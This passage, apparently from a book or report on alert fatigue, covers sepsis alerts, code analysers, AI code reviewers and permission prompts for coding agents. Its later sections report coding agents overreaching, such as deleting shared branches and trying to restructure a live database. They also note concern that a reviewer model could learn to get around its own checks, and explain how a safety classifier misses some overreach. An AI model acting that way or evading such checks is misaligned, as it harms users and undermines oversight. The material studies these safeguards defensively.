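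Epic disputed the result, which depends partly on what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but he considered the billing codes it relied on too imprecise. Other hospitals also got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and Michigan's figure was 0.63.

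The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the alert could repeat what the doctor already suspected. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87 per cent to 53 per cent when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. In Steyvers and Mayer's simulation, advice that repeated what users knew made them less likely to follow the next piece of advice.

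Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked this complaint against alert counts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Three weeks into the pandemic, the 24 hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients than three weeks before it, but the model produced 43 per cent more alerts a day. The extra alerts may well have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but they came when staff had the least time for them. An article in MedCity News (2021) reports that the alerts also distressed nurses who wondered at each one whether they were failing the patient.

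### How a good detector creates extra work

Suppose that one patient in 1,000 is developing sepsis, and that a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, like the detector described earlier, but catches only 90 per cent of real cases. Among 100,000 patients, 100 are developing sepsis, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 1,089 alerts are correct, or about 8 per cent. In general,

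precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of patients who have the condition, s is the share of real cases that the detector catches, and f is the share of other patients that it wrongly flags.

The earlier detector caught every case, but only 9 per cent of its alerts were correct. Reducing the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would help far more than catching every case, raising precision from 8 to 47 per cent. Nearly all the patients are healthy, so even a small error rate among them can produce many more false alerts than true ones.

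If each alert takes five minutes to check, staff spend about 91 hours to find 90 cases, or about an hour per case. That hour is worthwhile if nobody had noticed the sepsis, but wasted if treatment had already begun. It also leaves staff less time for other patients. AHRQ's *Nursing implications of an early warning system implemented to reduce adverse events* summarises interviews in which nurses who used a general early warning system raised this "opportunity cost", along with inaccuracy and interruptions.

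The rarity of sepsis explains only some of Michigan's false alarms. Nearly 7 per cent of the hospital stays in Wong's test involved sepsis, and the model wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the stays that didn't. If it had wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of them, about 70 per cent of its alerts would have been correct.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

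| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Precision over the whole stay | Alerts per case within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site. At MetroHealth, in Cleveland, it was very good at ranking patients by risk, yet four in five of those it flagged never developed sepsis. It ranked patients less well in Oregon, but a larger share of those it flagged there developed sepsis, because the condition was more than three times as common.

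The results in the last column are worse because it uses a narrower test. A model that recalculates every 15 minutes produces 96 scores a day for each patient, and an alert on Tuesday counts as false if the patient doesn't develop sepsis until Friday. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts about the same patient for some hours, which reduces the work but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

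### TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), whose sepsis alerts led to a page in the patient's electronic record. There, a doctor or other senior clinician had to confirm that the patient had sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information came in. The page listed the measurements behind the alert, with stars beside the most important, and clinicians could order treatment on the same page. Nurses had a section for their own assessment.

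Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of them, and for 53 per cent within an hour. Henry and colleagues say most other alert systems either get responses to 6 to 45 per cent of alerts or need dedicated staff. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

That 38 per cent isn't directly comparable with the Epic model's 12 per cent, because it rests on the judgement of clinicians who had just seen the alert. By the researchers' own criteria, 9,805 encounters involved sepsis, and TREWS caught 82 per cent of them. If each of those cases produced one alert, about a quarter of all the alerts were correct. This is roughly twice the Epic model's precision at Michigan, rather than the three times that the 38 per cent figure would imply.

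Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) reports that, among these patients, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The study was prospective, but it didn't randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. Clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts about complicated or unusual cases, and such patients might have done worse anyway. The study also compared prompt with late responses to TREWS, so it can't show how the same hospitals would have fared without it.

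A trial in Thailand provides stronger evidence for sepsis alerts of this kind. It randomly assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to ordinary care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reports that 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 per cent in the other group. Only three of the 11 studies in that review measured the alerts' effects on real patients. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points at another emergency department after nurses began receiving alerts from a deep-learning model. This result came from comparing the periods before and after the alerts began, so other improvements in care may have contributed.

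### Why clinicians said they used it

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at the community hospital that had replaced its irritating older alert with TREWS. All of them preferred TREWS. None fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly thought it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old alert had. They didn't think understanding the reasoning in a particular case would change their decisions, and they rarely had time to study the page's explanations. They resemble the employees at Tapestry, who accepted a model they couldn't follow, more than the signallers.

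Many clinicians said they used TREWS because a colleague or head of department had recommended it. They had also been able to question the developers and ask for changes. At the clinicians' request, TREWS delayed its alerts until a patient showed a sign of organ damage. This shortened the warning time, but a doctor at the bedside could now see something wrong and so check the alert quickly.

Clinicians also used the alerts to decide which patient to see next and to coordinate treatment, so some alerts were useful even when the diagnosis was already clear. But the researchers interviewed only people at one hospital who had used the system for at least six months, so they probably missed those who had given up on it. One of the researchers, Suchi Saria, founded a company that sells the technology.

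### Alert fatigue and justified overrides

Doctors and nurses who receive too many alerts start to dismiss them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of drug-safety systems, describes this "alert fatigue" as staff overriding more alerts and shifting from careful judgement to quick habit. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and felt less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than ten. The nurses with the most alerts may also have had the busiest shifts, so the alerts might not be the only cause.

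Warnings about drug interactions have some of the highest override rates. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review of shared alert systems, reports override rates of 49 to 96 per cent across health systems, with a median of 87 per cent. At one medical centre in the review, doctors and nurses received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and later checks found 92 per cent of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four that mattered. Someone who overrode 87 per cent of the 48 would have accepted about six, which could have included all four. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75 per cent fewer alerts.

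Overriding an alert can be the correct response. A doctor may already know about a drug interaction and be monitoring the patient for it. An alert can also go to someone who can't act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert that prompted doctors to verify a patient's home medications before the pharmacists had finished their part of the job. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) advises hospitals to consider the reasons for overrides and what happened to the patients, as well as the override rate, when judging an alert.

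*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that doctors who get used to dismissing useless alerts can start dismissing useful ones too. Removing the useless alerts is hard because doctors disagree about which they are. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* (2024) describes a machine-learning filter that predicted overrides with 91 to 96 per cent accuracy. But such a filter learns which alerts doctors ignore, which may include some they ought to read.

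Some clinicians have stopped relying on alerts. One person interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that nobody depended on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". A survey that asked only about fatigue would have missed this disuse.

### When an answer is compulsory

A hospital worried about ignored alerts can require staff to respond to each one before it will close. Suppose a nurse receives 20 alerts in a shift. Checking them all properly takes 100 minutes, at five minutes each, while dismissing them all takes less than two minutes, at five seconds each. The log shows a 100 per cent response rate either way, but at a precision of 8 per cent, one or two of those patients really are in danger. Software that requires a developer to give one approval after another creates the same temptation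 to respond without checking.

Asking doctors why they overrode an alert doesn't necessarily help. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and had to pick a reason from a list each time. In 650 of those cases, they chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These are sensible plans, but a doctor could also choose them just to dismiss the alert. Someone would have to check the patient's record, for example for a repeated measurement, to find out whether the doctor followed through.

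The 89 per cent response rate for TREWS has the same weakness, since dismissing an alert counted as evaluating it. Clinicians confirmed more than a third of the alerts they evaluated, so they weren't simply clearing every one, but some of the dismissals could still have been nominal use. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often sepsis developed in patients whose alerts were dismissed quickly and in those whose alerts took longer to dismiss.

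### Which differences mattered?

Answering a TREWS alert took more effort than acknowledging a warning, because clinicians had to open a page and record a judgement. That extra work can't by itself explain why TREWS did better, but less of it was wasted. TREWS raised about four alerts for each case it caught, while the Epic model at Michigan flagged about eight patients for each one. If clinicians judge an alert system by the total time it takes to find a real case, they could reasonably prefer the one that requires more work per alert.

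Greater precision may therefore explain much of the difference, and clinicians who ignored the Epic alerts may have trusted them only as much as their accuracy warranted. But TREWS also waited for signs that a doctor could verify and replaced an alert that people disliked, and its developers attended staff meetings and answered questions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives most weight to clinicians' involvement in the design, but notes that the systems also differed in their training data, the definition of sepsis, the hospitals and the support they provided. The 13 and 89 per cent aren't quite comparable either, because acknowledging a warning is different from entering a diagnosis.

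The second version of the Epic model offers a way to separate the effect of accuracy from other influences on whether staff respond to alerts. At all four health systems in the 2026 study, it replaced the first version while the workflow stayed the same. Precision at the chosen thresholds rose from 7–14 per cent to 13–26 per cent, but Wong and colleagues didn't report how often staff responded before and after the change. If responses rose sharply, accuracy had probably been the main obstacle. If they barely moved, the hospitals would have more reason to copy the way Johns Hopkins introduced TREWS.

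## Code checkers, from static analysis to AI reviewers

The second Epic model made sepsis alerts more accurate without changing the workflow. Facebook had earlier changed where developers saw warnings from a program that looks for faults in software, but left the program itself alone. Developers had acted on almost none of the warnings before the change, and they fixed over 70 per cent afterwards.

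Facebook's program is a static analyser, which searches code for faults without running it. Some analysers only look for simple patterns, such as an "if" without braces after it. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018), checking for missing braces would have caught a 2014 fault that made widely used security software accept invalid certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity.

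Most software companies also rely on code review, in which another developer reads a proposed change before it is merged into the shared code. On GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, a proposed change is called a pull request. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author revises the code until a reviewer approves it, and then someone merges it.

### Why developers left static analysers unused

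Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013) and watched most of them use an analyser. All 20 thought such tools were worthwhile, but 19 complained that the warnings were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to adjust, and 15 that the tools didn't fit the way they worked. Fourteen complained about the output, including false alarms and long, badly organised lists.

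Much of this is the effort of using the tool. Developers had to open a separate window to see the full list, wait for a slow analysis to finish, or search the web to find where a tool kept its settings. One said that "if it disrupts your flow, you’re not gonna use it". The researchers also describe a developer, based partly on one participant's account, who installed an analyser called FindBugs and was happy with it at first. She later went back to inspecting her code by hand because she preferred the extra work to the time and confusion of dealing with the tool.

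The interviews included only developers who had tried such tools, and they can't show which complaint made them stop using the tools. In *Why Can't Johnny Fix Vulnerabilities*, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2020) also blame awkward interfaces for developers abandoning tools that look for security faults.

### Three failures at Google

Google engineers tried three times to get colleagues to use FindBugs. In 2006 they began running it every night on all the company's code and listing the results on a web page. FindBugs found hundreds of faults, but few developers visited the page, which wasn't part of their normal work and mixed new problems with old ones.

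Next, the team sorted through each night's new warnings by hand and filed reports on the most important. In May 2009, hundreds of engineers took part in a week devoted to the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 outstanding warnings, filed reports on 1,746 and fixed 640, or 16 per cent of those reviewed. Many of the warnings were correct, but the faults weren't important enough to fix.

The third time, the team posted the warnings as comments in code review. False alarms made developers lose confidence in the tool. Each developer could also filter the warnings, so two people looking at the same change might see different ones. Google dropped the comments in 2011, when it replaced its code review software.

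### The same analysis in two places

Facebook's analyser, Infer, is much more complex internally than FindBugs. It works out how pieces of code in different files affect one another, and it took 61 steps to trace one fault in a widely used encryption library. At first, Infer ran every night over all the code for Facebook's Android app. Its team picked out 20 to 30 faults and assigned each to the developer who seemed best placed to fix it. Almost none of the developers fixed the faults, although the team believed that fewer than one in five of Infer's reports were false alarms.

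The team then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted its findings in code review, usually within about 20 minutes. Infer reported only faults that the change had introduced. The fix rate rose above 70 per cent, though the analysis and the rate of false alarms stayed the same.

A developer who receives a fault from a nightly list has to put aside the current task, remember or learn how the faulty code works, and decide whether the problem is theirs to fix. During code review, the developer already has the code in mind, knows it is theirs and expects to make changes. The repair may be no easier, but most of the preparation is already done. By reporting faults during review, Facebook shortened the time developers needed to start using the checker's results without changing how well the checker worked, which corresponds to a shorter time to engage the autopilot in Kirlik's model.

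But the two groups contained different faults. Those on the nightly list had already survived testing and everyday use, so they may have mattered less. Developers surveyed by Google considered 74 per cent of the faults in new code to be real problems, but only 21 per cent of those in code already in the shared collection. Some of Facebook's improvement may therefore have come from reporting faults that were more worth fixing. Google's third attempt also shows that placing warnings in code review isn't enough if too many are useless.

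### Google's rules for showing a warning

Google's later system, Tricorder, succeeded in code review where FindBugs had failed. Its designers counted a warning as an "effective false positive" whenever the developer did nothing about it, including when the warning was correct but the developer didn't understand it. They didn't count a mistaken warning if it led someone to tidy the code.

Sadowski and colleagues allowed up to 10 per cent effective false positives in code review. Sadowski chose that limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it seemed to suit developers. A warning also had to be easy to understand, explain how to fix the fault, and concern something that could make a real difference to the code. Reviewers could click "Please fix" to ask the code's author to deal with a warning, and anyone involved could click "Not useful" to complain about it. If a check drew too many complaints,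 the team switched it off until the check's author had improved it. In early 2018, developers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

About once a week, someone complained about one check, sure that it was wrong, but the check was right every time. The team reworded the warning to explain the fault more clearly, and the complaints stopped.

Google put its most reliable checks in the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Google had found that developers ignored compiler warnings, so these checks stopped the program from building, which left developers no choice about using them. To make this tolerable, Google allowed no effective false positives and first fixed every existing case of the fault across its code.

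### OpenAI's choice of fewer false alarms

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a pull request and comments on it as a human reviewer would. It can find faults that nobody has written a rule for, but it can also make many comments that aren't worth reading. In 2024, OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4’s mistakes with GPT-4* described CriticGPT, a research model that can be adjusted to trade off looking harder for faults against inventing fewer of them.

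OpenAI later built a reviewer for everyday use, which checks every pull request in the company and, by October 2025, more than 100,000 a day elsewhere. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that safeguards often fail because they are so slow or noisy that people bypass them. They therefore accepted what they call "modestly reduced recall" (recall is the share of real faults that a tool catches) in exchange for higher precision. Their aim was to post the comments with the highest value for

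P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If S is the saving from a correct comment, C the cost of checking it and F the extra cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth posting when its chance of being correct is greater than

(C + F) / (S + F).

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment that would save an hour is worth posting if it has more than a 21 per cent chance of being correct. One that would prevent 1,000 minutes of emergency repairs is worth posting at 1.5 per cent. A comment about a spelling mistake that would save four minutes isn't worth posting even if it's certainly correct, because checking it takes five.

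With these numbers, even some very doubtful warnings about serious faults are worth showing by this formula, so high precision isn't always best. The case for precision is stronger if false alarms make developers neglect later comments, including correct ones. If that raises the time lost to each false alarm to 100 minutes, the thresholds become 66 per cent for minor faults and about 10 per cent for serious ones. A single precision target for all comments would therefore be too strict for serious faults and too lax for minor ones. OpenAI lets teams adjust the balance with written instructions for each project.

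Better technology can also improve both precision and recall. When OpenAI let the reviewer read the rest of the code and run it, rather than showing it only the proposed change, the reviewer found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms.

### How often developers act on AI comments

Trębacz and colleagues report that developers change their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. In an independent study, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates on GitHub. They studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Their data ended in November 2025 and included 16 AI reviewers from different companies.

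| Source | What it counted | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments that led the author to change the code | 52.7% | not reported |
| Zhong and colleagues | Reviews of human-written code that led to a related change without further discussion | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested replacement code that authors adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |

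These figures measure different things. If an author agrees with a comment but fixes the fault another way, OpenAI's figure might count that as acting on the comment, but the last row would not count it as adopting replacement code. Zhong and colleagues also counted suggestions as rejected if the whole pull request was abandoned. The second row is closer to OpenAI's measure, and AI reviewers still did only about half as well as humans on it.

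OpenAI tuned its reviewer for precision and measured it partly on its own staff, so a higher figure isn't surprising. Open-source developers may also be less willing to take advice from a bot. They adopted 16.7 per cent of the AI reviewers' suggestions about defects and 16.8 per cent of those about improving the code, so fussy remarks about style don't fully explain the low adoption rate. The code grew more in length and complexity after they adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones.

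Between 85 and 87 per cent of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended without a reply. The code's author may have fixed the fault, considered the comment and disagreed, or never read it. Human reviewers ask more questions. "Understanding" comments, such as questions about why the author removed something, made up 31 per cent of their comments on human-written code, while over 95 per cent of AI comments pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement.

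### Twice as much code per reviewer

AI reviewers have spread partly because AI now writes much more of the code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) says developers there often waited hours for a first human review, which was one reason the company built its own AI reviewer. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) claims that the company's average time to merge a pull request has fallen by 58 per cent since it introduced a review bot. OpenHands makes coding agents, and its before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the bot's effect from the effects of other changes.

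*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

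| | Before the growth | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Reviewers did at least as much as before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 a year later. The number that received a written comment from a human rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number without one rose from 61 to 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved twice as many as before without commenting.

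Some of those silent approvals may have been nominal use of code review. Others may have come from reviewers who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or who trusted the AI reviewer to have caught anything serious. The records don't distinguish between these cases, or show whether people commented less because of the AI reviewer or because they had too much to read.

AI review didn't make careful human review faster either. He and colleagues measured the time within which 90% of merged pull requests went from start to finish. For those with a written human comment, this time rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked at 66 hours and then fell, because more of them skipped review with written human comments. A company that looked only at its overall merge time could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become faster.

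Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers on GitHub also exchanged 11.8 per cent more comments about AI-written code than about human-written code. In one conversation, an AI agent kept offering to do things it couldn't do, such as creating a pull request.

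Studies of public code partly agree with the company's experience. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human stayed at about 80 per cent for those with no trace of AI, and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor instead of by pull request, so a few prolific people may account for it. By June 2026, though, comments had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 rate on pull requests that used AI, and to 46 per cent on those that didn't. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review.

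The company hadn't suffered an obvious drop in quality. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, and they didn't do a disproportionate amount of repair work after merging AI-written code. But neither measure would capture unnoticed security holes or code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

### What a precise reviewer misses

An AI reviewer with few false alarms is attractive when human reviewers have little time, but it will usually miss more faults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious fault. On a cautious setting, the AI reviewer posts 60 comments, of which 54 are correct, so it has a precision of 90 per cent and misses 46 faults. On a more sensitive setting, it posts 200 comments, of which 80 are correct, so its precision drops to 40 per cent but it misses 20 faults.

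If each comment takes ten minutes to check, the extra 140 comments take about 23 hours and reveal 26 more faults, or roughly 54 minutes per fault. That time is worthwhile if one of those faults could expose customers' data, but it may be more than the developers are willing to spend, particularly if someone else would have to deal with the consequences of a missed fault. Metering similarly burdened some people and benefited others.

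The sensitive setting is better only if developers keep reading the comments. If they read every comment on the cautious setting, they find 54 faults. They would have to read at least 67.5 per cent of the comments on the sensitive setting to find as many. If false alarms led them to read only half, they would find 40, fewer than on the cautious setting despite its lower recall.

OpenAI's choice depends on how quickly developers stop reading the reviewer's comments as precision falls. Google's experience with FindBugs suggests that they do stop, but doesn't show at what level of precision. A company could find out by varying the AI reviewer's sensitivity between teams, planting known faults in each team's code, and counting how many reach the finished product.

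### Acceptance as a measure of safety

It is easy to count the comments developers accept, and a tool that nobody acts on can't improve safety. But the acceptance rate leaves out faults the reviewer didn't comment on, so a reviewer could get a perfect score by commenting only on glaring mistakes. In the example, moving to the cautious setting could raise acceptance from 40 to 90 per cent while more than doubling the number of missed faults.

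Developers can also reject good comments and accept bad ones. At Google, for example, a correct check drew weekly complaints. OpenHands calculates its bot's precision as the share of its suggestions that authors incorporate, which assumes that the authors' decisions are right. This measure is less reliable when an AI agent makes the changes. Authors at OpenAI often use Codex, the company's coding agent, to help them respond to comments, so accepting a doubtful suggestion may take less effort than working out whether it's right.

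The AI reviewer may share the weaknesses of the system that wrote the code. OpenAI uses the same underlying model for both jobs, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that it's learning to get around its own checks. Authors changed the code after 46 per cent of comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 per cent for human-written ones, and Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But these rates wouldn't reveal a fault that the model missed both when writing and when reviewing the code. In a separate test on faults that people had already found, the reviewer caught fewer in Codex's code than in human code.

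OpenAI also warns that teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. A precise reviewer could encourage this misuse, since developers who find that its comments are nearly always right may assume that a review without comments is equally reliable. In the example, 946 of the 1,000 pull requests have no correct warning on the cautious setting, and 46 of those contain a serious fault. Companies could estimate how many serious faults are missed in their own code by having experienced developers closely read a random sample of the pull requests that the AI reviewer passed.

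A company can also send warnings that would annoy ordinary developers to specialists instead of discarding them. Facebook accepted more false alarms from Zoncolan, an analyser that looks for security and privacy faults, than from tools that check style. Only Zoncolan's most reliable warnings went straight to the developer who wrote the change. Less certain ones went to a security engineer on duty, who could block the change, and the least certain went on a list for specialists to search later. Facebook also counted the faults that Zoncolan should have caught but that security reviews or outsiders found instead. After more than two years it knew of about 11, though there may have been others that nobody had found.

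## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

Code review happens before a change joins the shared code, but a coding agent can do harm before then, for example by deleting a folder or sending a file to a website. Makers of coding agents have therefore usually had them ask the user for permission first.

A developer using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, types a request, such as to fix a failing test, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. In its manual mode, it needs permission to run commands, edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). It shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer.

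A permission prompt is a very simple safeguard, since it involves no calculation and takes one keypress to answer. But a long task can produce dozens of prompts, and the user has to work out what each command would do.

### Isolation, no prompts, or a classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three alternatives to answering every prompt, two of which are running the agent in a sandbox and switching the prompts off. A sandbox confines the agent's commands to certain files and limits its network access. It is safe but needs upkeep, because someone has to configure it for each new capability. Work that needs the network or the rest of the computer also breaks the isolation. Switching the prompts off needs no upkeep but gives no protection.

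The third is auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides in the user's place. Anthropic introduced it in *Auto mode for Claude Code* in March 2026, as an opt-in preview for people who would otherwise have switched the prompts off.

Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' mishaps. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from the shared copy of the code. Another tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic blames overeagerness, meaning the agents were trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

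### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent search and read files without approval, and also lets it edit files inside the project folder, because developers can usually undo those edits. The classifier checks the rest, including most commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly decides whether to allow an action, with instructions to block it if in doubt. If the first stage would block the action, the second reasons more carefully and makes the final decision. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

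Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of overreach, which employees had refused at the time or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts the ordinary actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through more than twice as many overreaching ones. With 52 cases, the true share missed could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

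A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 ordinary actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

This arrangement also leaves the agent, rather than the user, to deal with most false alarms. If one action in 1,000 is an overreach, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40, a precision of about 17 per cent. Hospital staff often override alerts with precision that low, because each one takes up their time. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually tries something else, and the user may never notice.

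### Approval fatigue

In its post on the design of auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026. The company attributes this largely to approval fatigue, in which people who have answered many prompts stop paying attention to them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, though. Most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The classifier, which does not tire, allows 99.6 per cent of ordinary actions.

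Users treated plans differently from permission prompts. Claude Code can describe how it intends to do a task before it starts, and users rejected 39 per cent of these plans. A plan covers the whole task and arrives once, before the developer has moved on to something else. People evidently push back when the agent asks them about something they care about. But they may reject a plan because they want a better design, so the rejection rates for plans and permission prompts don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

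Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. About 62 per cent of users had at some point either switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that approved certain commands in advance, and Anthropic considers many of these rules too broad to offer much protection.

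*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from interviews with 18 people who use agents in software work and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent reported reading requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimming them, and 20.6 per cent approving by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. Another, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, said he wouldn't read anything.

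These figures are self-reported, and the researchers recruited partly through online groups about AI agents, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, attention seems to vary with the request. About 77 per cent of respondents said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests.

Ignoring some prompts may be sensible. If one prompt in 1,000 concerns a dangerous command, and reading each prompt takes ten seconds, a developer spends almost three hours reading to find each one. That is not worthwhile if the worst outcome is losing an afternoon's work on a personal project, but it is if the worst outcome is losing a customer database. A developer who gets used to approving everything on personal projects may do the same on projects where mistakes are more serious.

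Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Software that learned from a tired user's clicks could wrongly record a preference for allowing everything.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people read the prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

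The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that the classifier allowed. Using both checks would therefore have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, and would still have missed 110.

This is much better evidence of nominal use than the 97 per cent approval rate, because a careful reader should have refused the planted command. But Anthropic designed the study and makes the product the results favour. Fewer interruptions also let customers give their agents more work, so the company had a commercial reason to want this result.

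The testers weren't working on their own projects either, and may reasonably not have cared whether a command would destroy a stranger's practice files. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31 per cent said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Developers might therefore catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands in code they are responsible for. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

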